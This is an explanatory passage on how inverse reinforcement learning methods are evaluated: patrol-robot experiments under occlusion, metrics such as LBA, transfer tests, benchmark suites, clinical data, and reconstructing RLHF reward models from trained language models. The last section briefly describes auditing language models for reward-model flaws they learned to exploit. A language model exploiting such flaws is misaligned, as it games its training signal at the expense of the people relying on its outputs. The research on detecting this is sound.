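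An experimenter could avoid choosing a time limit by running every trial for 1,650 seconds and recording when the robot reached the goal. The experimenter could then calculate the success rate for any earlier deadline from the same runs, as long as the robot's plans did not depend on the deadline. Plotting success rate against deadline for two learners with equal LBA would show whether the slower one eventually caught up.

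### Comparing learners by their relative accuracy

Arora and colleagues compared their method with GAIL, an imitation method. GAIL trains a policy to behave so much like the expert that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish the two. GAIL's LBA never exceeded 52 per cent.

That figure arises partly because LBA counts states that the patrollers do not visit. Even with a full view of the hallway, GAIL has no examples of how to act in those states. The IRL learner can plan in them because it knows the transition probabilities and has only six weights to learn. Its advantage on LBA may therefore be larger than its advantage in predicting the actual patrol. Arora and colleagues left GAIL out of the trials with physical robots because of its poor results in simulation, so no success rate is available for it.

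Relative LBA is the drop in LBA under occlusion divided by the LBA with a full view, so lower is better. A fall from 50 to 40 per cent and a fall from 90 to 72 per cent both give a relative LBA of 20 per cent. With few trajectories, GAIL and the incremental learner had about the same relative LBA, but GAIL needed significantly more trajectories to get back to its own full-view accuracy, at both 30 and 70 per cent visibility.

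This is reasonable evidence that occlusion slowed GAIL down more, but a worse learner can get a better ratio. A learner whose LBA stays at 52 per cent gets a perfect score of 0, while one whose LBA falls from 90 to 54 per cent scores 40, even though it predicts more actions correctly. Reporting both LBAs next to the ratio would prevent this misreading.

Arora's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Imperfect Observations*, adapted LBA to tasks with continuous actions, such as the forces on a simulated robot's joints. The score for a state is 1 minus the ratio of the distance between the learner's and expert's actions to the largest possible distance. This score can also be too high for a poor learner. If each force ranges from −1 to 1, a learner that never applies force is at most half the largest distance from the expert's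 action, so it scores at least 50 per cent whatever the expert does. But with the patrollers' four discrete actions, a learner that always picks the same one can score close to zero.

### Other maps and physical robots

The later experiments used three maps, which differ in several ways at once:

| Map | States | Patrollers | Share visible | Success measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hallways off a corridor | 192 | 1 | about 30% | no |
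| Hallway | 124 | 2 | 30 to 100% in simulation, about 32% with physical robots | yes |
| Office floor with rooms | 184 | 2 | about 18% | yes, with physical robots |

Arora describes these experiments as varying the occlusion, the number of states and the number of patrollers, but only occlusion varied on its own, in the simulated hallway. Comparing maps cannot isolate the effect of size or of a second patroller, because the features and the visible share changed too. The dissertation's term "30% occlusion" can also mislead, because it means that 70 per cent of the information is missing.

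On the 192-state map, the incremental learner again matched the batch learner's LBA and ILE in much less time. The charts' scales run from 60 to 90 per cent for LBA and from 40 to 70 per cent for ILE, so the loss of value was again large. Arora and colleagues drew these trajectories directly from the patroller's policy, without simulating the robots' movements, and did not measure success. They said their earlier experiments had shown that success depends mainly on learning performance. That is fair if learning performance includes speed, but LBA and ILE alone did not predict the difference in success in the hallway.

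In the physical trials, the learner averaged its observations over two seconds to estimate each patroller's position and direction. In the hallway, the incremental learner's success rate came close to 40 per cent and was consistently higher than the batch learner's. The incremental learner timed out more often than in simulation, but much less often than the batch learner.

The office floor is the most direct example of equally accurate learners differing in success rate. With few trajectories, the two learners had similar LBA, but the incremental learner's success rate rose while the batch learner's stayed flat. The incremental learner reached 35 per cent success after about 22 trajectories, or 110 observed steps, 10 percentage points above the batch learner. Its timeout rate stayed below 10 per cent, while the batch learner's passed 40 per cent.

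Timeouts could account for the whole gap in success rate here. Among the runs each learner finished, the batch learner succeeded in roughly 42 per cent (25 of every 60) and the incremental learner in roughly 39 per cent (35 of every 90). The calculation is rough because the highest rates may not come from the same number of trajectories. With 50 trials per data point, the 10-point difference in success could also be due to chance, but the 30-point difference in timeouts is very unlikely to be.

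Arora and colleagues assumed they knew the patrollers' true policies when they computed LBA and ILE for these physical runs. The office floor's reward also included a weight of −1 for being in a room, so normalised ILE is not comparable between the office floor and the hallway.

Arora's dissertation has a similar example from onion sorting. The learner had to infer separate rewards for two ways of sorting from recordings that mixed them. An incremental version of the method lost about as little value as the batch version and took up to 75 per cent less time. The robot then used each technique to sort 24 onions, half of them blemished. The onions stayed on the table only for a limited time.

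| Blemished onions binned, out of 12 | Human expert | Batch | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting each onion closely | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Rolling the onions to check several at once | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Arora attributes the incremental learner's higher scores to its finishing learning sooner, which left it more time to sort. The explanation is plausible, but the difference is a single onion for each technique. Giving both robots the same sorting time after learning would show whether any difference remained.

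### Learning speed in more recent methods

A stored average of feature totals works because the patrollers' reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. A neural-network reward's internal features change during training. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed an online method for this case. It keeps the current network parameters and a matrix that sets how far to move each parameter. After every new piece of expert behaviour, it updates both and discards the data.

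In simulated control tasks, Ghanem and colleagues scored each method by its average reward over all training episodes, as a fraction of the expert's reward. On Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, their method scored 0.68 and the best of five others scored 0.25. On Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, the scores were almost equal, at 0.803 and 0.799.

This average combines learning speed with the quality of the final result. If one learner reaches 0.9 immediately and another climbs steadily to 0.9 over the first half of training, their averages are 0.9 and 0.675, although they end up equally good. The average suits a robot that has to act while it learns, but someone who wants only the finished reward would need the final scores.

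Another test of early learning varies how much of a trip the learner has seen. In Liu and Zhu (2024), *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner watches a simulated gunman walk through a building and updates its reward after every step. It fills in the unseen part of the route with its current policy, much as EM fills in missing data, and uses experience from related tasks to make up for having only one trajectory. After 80 of the 140 steps (57 per cent), its policy reached the gunman's target in every test.

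Plotting success against the share of the trip observed shows how much information the learner needs, independent of any time limit. Success here means that the learned policy reaches the same place as the expert. This is easier than getting past two patrollers unseen, so the 100 per cent is not comparable with the 65 per cent in the patrol study. Liu and Zhu point out that each update has to finish before the next step arrives. To find out whether a rescuer could act on the inference in time, an experimenter would have to add the computing time to the 80 steps.

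In the patrol study, the learner knew the transition probabilities, so it could test a candidate reward by calculation. Many robots have to try out a policy in the real world instead. According to *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), current IRL methods can need thousands of such trials. At one minute each, 1,000 trials would take almost 17 hours, even with a faster processor.

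## How is a recovered reward tested in new conditions or without a known true reward?

A recovered reward is meant to remain useful when conditions change. Experimenters who know the true reward can test this by changing the environment and training a new policy on the recovered reward. Outsiders don't know the true reward behind a doctor's decisions or a commercial language model, so researchers must use less direct checks.

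### Retraining in a changed environment

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier test in which an algorithm learned from demonstrations by a simulated four-legged "ant". The testers then disabled two of the ant's legs. The expert's gait no longer works, but a learner that has recovered a reward for running forward can use that reward to find a new gait.

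To test a recovered reward in new conditions, the experimenter learns the reward in the original environment, freezes it, changes the transition probabilities and trains a new policy on it. The score is the new policy's return under the true reward, often as a fraction of the best return possible in the changed environment. Without that comparison, a low return might only mean the new environment is harder.

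Testing in a single changed environment can reveal little about a recovered reward. On the nine squares, when crates block the top-left and bottom-right corners, the best policy crosses the mud and is worth 0.25. A learner with the right station weight but a mud weight of −0.8 instead of −0.5 also crosses, so it gets 100 per cent of the best return. With a mud weight of −0.82, it stays put and gets nothing. So the test shows only whether the mud weight is above or below −0.81.

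Now suppose the mud spreads to the two squares next to the station. Every route then has two muddy squares and is worth 0.66 − 0.5 × (0.81 + 0.73), or about −0.11, so the robot should stay put. A learner does so only if its mud weight is below −0.43. Passing both tests narrows the weight to between −0.81 and −0.43, which repeating the first test could never do. (The best return in the second test is 0, so the score there has to be the loss itself and not a fraction.)

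Tran and colleagues used the fraction of the best return in RecSim, a simulator of people using a recommendation service. Each simulated user has different preferences among four topics. At every step the user sees ten items and either clicks one or skips them all. Each topic's items lose all appeal for the rest of the session after a set number of clicks, between five and eight. The researchers learned each user's reward and then made that user's favourite topic increasingly rare, so users entered states (combinations of past clicks) that they had seldom or never reached before. With only 6,561 states, the researchers could compute optimal policies exactly, so poor training could not explain a low score.

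The method pools data from all users by assuming that a few shared patterns underlie their choices. It achieved the highest fraction of the best return at every level of change. Copying users' actions did about as well when nothing changed but did worse as the favourite topic became rarer. Two methods designed for a single expert lost about 17 percentage points of the best return for every additional 10 per cent of time spent in states the user had not visited before. The pooled method showed no clear change (a gain of 2.6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3.2 to 8.3).

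Tran and colleagues also studied a driving simulator and a grid of four rooms, but did not run the transfer test in either. Ordinary trips there already covered everything that affected the reward, so plausible changes did not send the agents anywhere new enough. The evidence for transfer therefore comes from one small simulator.

### Correlation on visited and unvisited states

In all three environments, Tran and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between the learned and true rewards, separately for states that an agent had visited and states that only other agents had visited. The table gives the correlations on unvisited states for groups of eight agents.

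| | Decisions per agent | Pooled method | Each agent separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100 | 0.88 | −0.11 |
| Driving | 500 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Four rooms | 500 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RecSim | 500 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

The last column shows the method based on classification and a few regressions, fitted to one agent at a time. With 100 driving decisions, its reward in unvisited states was no better than a guess. More driving data largely solved the problem because the agents eventually visited almost every state. In RecSim, users tire of topics, which leaves gaps that more data of the same kind does not fill.

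Pooling helps only if the agents who visit a state differ in ways that distinguish one preference from another. If everyone who reaches a state likes sport and music equally, we cannot separate the two preferences from their choices there. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting observations, in selected states, of the agents who revealed most about one pattern of preferences. For comparison, they deleted the same number of observations elsewhere without targeting those agents. The error in the targeted pattern grew as they deleted more observations. The extra error was concentrated in that pattern, so the smaller amount of data could not alone explain it.

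These correlations do not cover states that no agent reached, because the "unvisited" states are ones that some other agent visited. The researchers also adjusted the true rewards to average zero across the actions in each state, as their method assumes, but real preferences may not satisfy that condition.

In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) correlated learned and true rewards over one set of samples, without separating visited from unvisited states. Their method recovers a reward in a fixed sequence of steps instead of alternating between improving the reward and the policy. Across three PointMaze mazes, the simulated Franka Kitchen and two other robot tasks, its average Pearson correlation was 0.77, against 0.66 for AIRL, and its average rank correlation was 0.85, against 0.74.

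Differences in scale and zero point don't affect Pearson correlation, but potential shaping can. The shaped reward in the three-square corridor ranks every policy in the same order as the original, yet its correlation with the original is −0.95 over the four moves in the earlier table. A low correlation in Chen and colleagues' results may therefore partly reflect harmless shaping. Standardising both rewards first, as EPIC and STARC do, would remove this problem.

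For the mazes and the kitchen, Chen and colleagues also trained a new policy on each finished reward. They measured its success rate in the mazes and the average number of kitchen subtasks it completed, out of four. Their method had the best or nearly the best final score in most settings. This test is stricter than evaluating the policy trained alongside the reward, as AIRL's failures in PointMaze showed. However, the new policies ran in the original environments, so the results show only that the rewards can train a policy from scratch there. They do not show that the rewards work in new conditions, although Chen and colleagues describe them as transferable.

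### Shared test suites

Researchers who design their own changes to an environment may choose ones that suit their method, even unintentionally. Two suites from 2020 offered shared tests instead.

MAGICAL, from Toyer and colleagues, has eight tasks in which a robot pushes coloured blocks around a flat simulated world. All demonstrations of a task start from the same arrangement. Most test versions change one aspect of the task, such as the blocks' colours, their shapes, the friction and motor strength, the whole layout, or the positions by a small amount. Another version changes the number of blocks along with their appearance and position, and a final version combines all the changes that apply to the task. Scores run from 0 for a robot that does nothing to 1 for a perfect demonstrator. A learner that fails only when the colours change probably relies too much on colour.

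Toyer and colleagues found that existing methods overfitted badly to the demonstrated arrangement. Common remedies, such as randomly altering the training images, helped with small changes but not with ones that required substantially different behaviour. Their main baselines, GAIL and direct copying of actions, produce policies, so the results give little evidence about whether an explicit reward would have transferred better. Researchers could use the suite to test this by retraining a policy on the learned reward in each version.

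*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) takes the opposite approach, using very small tasks that each expose one weakness. In one, a safe path earns 1, while a short cut has an equal chance of earning 1 or −100. The short cut is worth −49.5 on average, but a learner that ignores chance may conclude that the reward favours the short cut.

Another pair of tasks lets the agent end the run early and differs only in whether each step earns 1 or −1. Two of the three GAIL implementations tested matched the expert when steps earned 1 but did worse than random when they earned −1, because they always prolonged the run. The third had the opposite bias. Testing on only one of the tasks would have made a software fault look like successful learning of the expert's goal.

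In a third task, the expert starts at the root of a small tree and always goes to the best leaf, while the learner starts on a branch that the expert never enters. The demonstrations contain no information about which leaf on that branch is better, so failure does not show that the inference was poor. The learner needs other data, such as comparisons between outcomes, to succeed reliably.

Neither suite varies how much of the expert the learner can see. MAGICAL shows the full state in images. DERAIL's NoisyObs task puts 20 irrelevant random numbers alongside the agent's correct coordinates, so it tests whether a learner can ignore distractions, not whether it can cope with errors in what it sees. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) labels test environments as fully or partially observable, but the label refers to what the acting agent can see, not how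 much a learner sees of the expert. Researchers could add occlusion to either suite by deleting steps from the demonstrations, and the existing scores would still apply.

The 2026 studies by Tran and Chen and their colleagues used neither suite. They used other simulators and different scores, so their results are hard to compare with each other or with the 2020 results.

### Predicting actions the learner has not seen

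When the true reward is unknown, researchers can still test how well a recovered reward predicts behaviour. They set aside some trajectories, fit a reward to the rest and compute the average log probability that the resulting policy gives to the actions in the set-aside trajectories. This held-out likelihood reveals overfitting to chance patterns in the training data. It does not distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy, and it does not test transfer if the set-aside trajectories come from the same conditions as the rest.

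This score also cannot show whether the expert chose badly or the dataset omits information the expert used. In an example from Benac and colleagues, treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset omits blood pressure. The best a learner can do is give A a probability of 0.25 and B a probability of 0.75 for every patient. Its average log probability is then 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or about −0.56, whereas perfect prediction would score 0.

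In a second hypothetical hospital, B is best for everyone, but careless doctors give A to a random quarter of patients. The two datasets look the same, and the held-out likelihood is again −0.56. Data from more patients would only make that figure more precise. Under a soft policy with β = 1, the learner estimates in both hospitals that B's reward is ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than A's. A policy that maximises this reward gives everyone B, which is right in the second hospital but wrong for a quarter of patients in the first.

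### How much information would have to be missing?

Benac and colleagues assume the doctors are good and estimate how much information must then be missing. They look for the smallest change that would make the recorded actions appear close to optimal.

Their method first fits one shared reward to all the recorded data and freezes it. It then gives each trajectory n its own adjustments:

Rₙ(x,a) = R(x,a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ(k,a)

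Here x is the recorded state and each μₖ is a point in the space of recorded states. The factor κ is 1 at μₖ and falls towards 0 with distance, and zₙ(k,a) raises or lowers the reward for action a near μₖ. A penalty keeps the adjustments small and sets most unnecessary ones close to zero. The reported size is the sum of the adjustments' absolute values, averaged over trajectories. Freezing the shared reward ensures that the adjustments explain only what the recorded data could not.

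Suppose that each doctor's actual choice in the first hospital must have a probability of 0.95. For a patient with low blood pressure, A's reward starts 1.10 below B's and must end up ln 19, or 2.94, above it, an adjustment of 4.04. For the other patients, B's lead must grow from 1.10 to 2.94, an adjustment of about 1.85. The average adjustment is 0.25 × 4.04 + 0.75 × 1.85, or 2.40. The careless hospital would also get 2.40, because its data are the same. The average adjustment therefore estimates missing information only if the doctors really are good, and it provides no evidence that they are.

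The table gives the results on three kinds of data. Accuracy is the percentage of actions the model matches. For the navigation tasks, it is measured only in the areas where the hidden information matters.

| Data and available information | Accuracy with shared reward | Accuracy with adjustments | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: one hidden variable, one choice | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation: one hidden variable, two choices | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
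| Navigation: two hidden variables, two choices | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer: all features but one | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer: time and two tissue measurements | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Cancer: time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded features | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

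In the navigation tasks, the expert uses hidden yes-or-no variables to decide whether to turn left or right. One variable required about the same adjustment whether it controlled one turn or two, while two independent variables required more than twice as much. This supports the view that the size of the adjustment reflects how much information is missing, not how many decisions that information affects.

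The cancer simulator has 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy. The adjustments grew as the researchers hid more features, and they also showed in which months information was lacking. When the learner saw only the time, the largest adjustments were near months 3, 9 and 22, where the shared reward predicted poorly.

The intensive-care data cover 1,684 stays by patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians chose no treatment, a drug to raise blood pressure, intravenous fluid, or both. Adding weak predictors to the time barely changed the size of the adjustments, but adding all the recorded features cut it by 59 per cent. The same clinicians made the same decisions in all three rows, so differences in their skill cannot explain this drop. The remaining 5.63 may reflect skill, things clinicians noticed at the bedside, different habits among clinicians, or inconsistent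 decisions. It is not directly comparable with the cancer results, because the tasks differ in number of actions, trajectory length and the number of places where adjustments can be made.

The accuracy with adjustments measures fit, not prediction, because the method chooses each trajectory's adjustments using the actions in that trajectory. With 30 locations and four actions, each intensive-care stay has 120 possible adjustments but an average of only about 59 recorded decisions. Benac and colleagues note that their accuracy of around 90 per cent exceeds the 50 to 60 per cent of earlier methods on this task. The shared reward's 63.2 per cent is a fairer figure to compare with those methods, since nobody knows a new patient's adjustments in advance.

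A hospital could record a suspected missing variable, such as how ill the patient looked, for a new group of patients. If the variable predicted the clinicians' choices and the size fell, missing information would be the better explanation.

### Retraining a language model on a reconstructed reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains many language models to produce responses that score highly with a reward model, which is itself trained on people's preferences between responses. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the reward from the trained language model's responses, to find flaws in the reward that the language model had learned to exploit. They tested the method with five existing reward models, so they knew the true reward.

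The expert here is the model after RLHF, and the baseline is the same model before it. For each prompt, a separate network received one response from the expert and four from the baseline, and learned a score R that identifies the expert's:

P(response i is the expert's) = exp(R(i)) / Σⱼ exp(R(j))

Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. R's scores are therefore comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

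To check R, Beigi and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the baseline on it, with the same settings as the original RLHF, and compared this retrained model with the expert in four ways. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently two models distribute probability over responses, and is zero if they are identical. The reward gap is the expert's average true reward minus the retrained model's. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's response to the expert's, so 50 per cent means no overall preference. Finally, standard tests of knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics (GSM8K) checked whether retraining had damaged the model's general abilities. Across the five reward models, the KL divergence averaged 0.026, the reward gap 0.14 and the win rate 48.0 per cent, and the two models' average scores on each test differed by at most half a point.

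A separate comparison with other ways of reproducing the expert helps to interpret these figures:

| | KL divergence from expert | True reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitating the expert's responses | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Retraining on the reconstructed reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
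| Expert | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

Retraining reduced the divergence from the baseline's 0.0458 to 0.024, a drop of just under half, but it recovered 94 per cent of the expert's gain in true reward (2.26 out of 2.40). A model can come close to the expert's reward while still behaving noticeably differently, as with the two routes across the grid.

The average win rate also hides differences between reward models. For one, ArmoRM-8B, the win rate was 45.8 per cent, with a margin of 2.5 points, so the judge did prefer the expert. Even with a win rate of exactly 50 per cent, the retrained model could do better than the expert on some kinds of prompt and worse on others.

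Success in this check does not by itself show that R matches the reward used in training. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the baseline. With that penalty, the best policy for a reward R gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀ × exp(R / β)

where π₀ is the baseline's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. If R equals β times the logarithm of the expert's probability divided by the baseline's, this policy is exactly the expert, however the expert came about. A model that had merely learned to copy one person's writing style would pass too, although no reward model had played any part in its training. DPO, which trains on preferences between responses without fitting a separate reward model, came even closer to the expert.

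The check therefore shows that R captures enough of the difference between the two models to reproduce most of the expert's gain from the same starting point. Comparing R with the true reward on the same responses gives better evidence that the two are similar. Their rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and they ranked 84 to 88 per cent of response pairs in the same order. An auditor of a commercial model with an unknown reward could still measure the divergence, the win rate and the test scores, but not the reward gap or these correlations.

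A harder test would involve retraining under changed conditions, as in the test of the ant with disabled legs. Researchers could use R to retrain a different baseline, or weaken the penalty so that the model moves further from the responses on which R was trained. If the true reward then stopped rising while R kept rising, R would have errors that retraining under the original conditions had not exposed.
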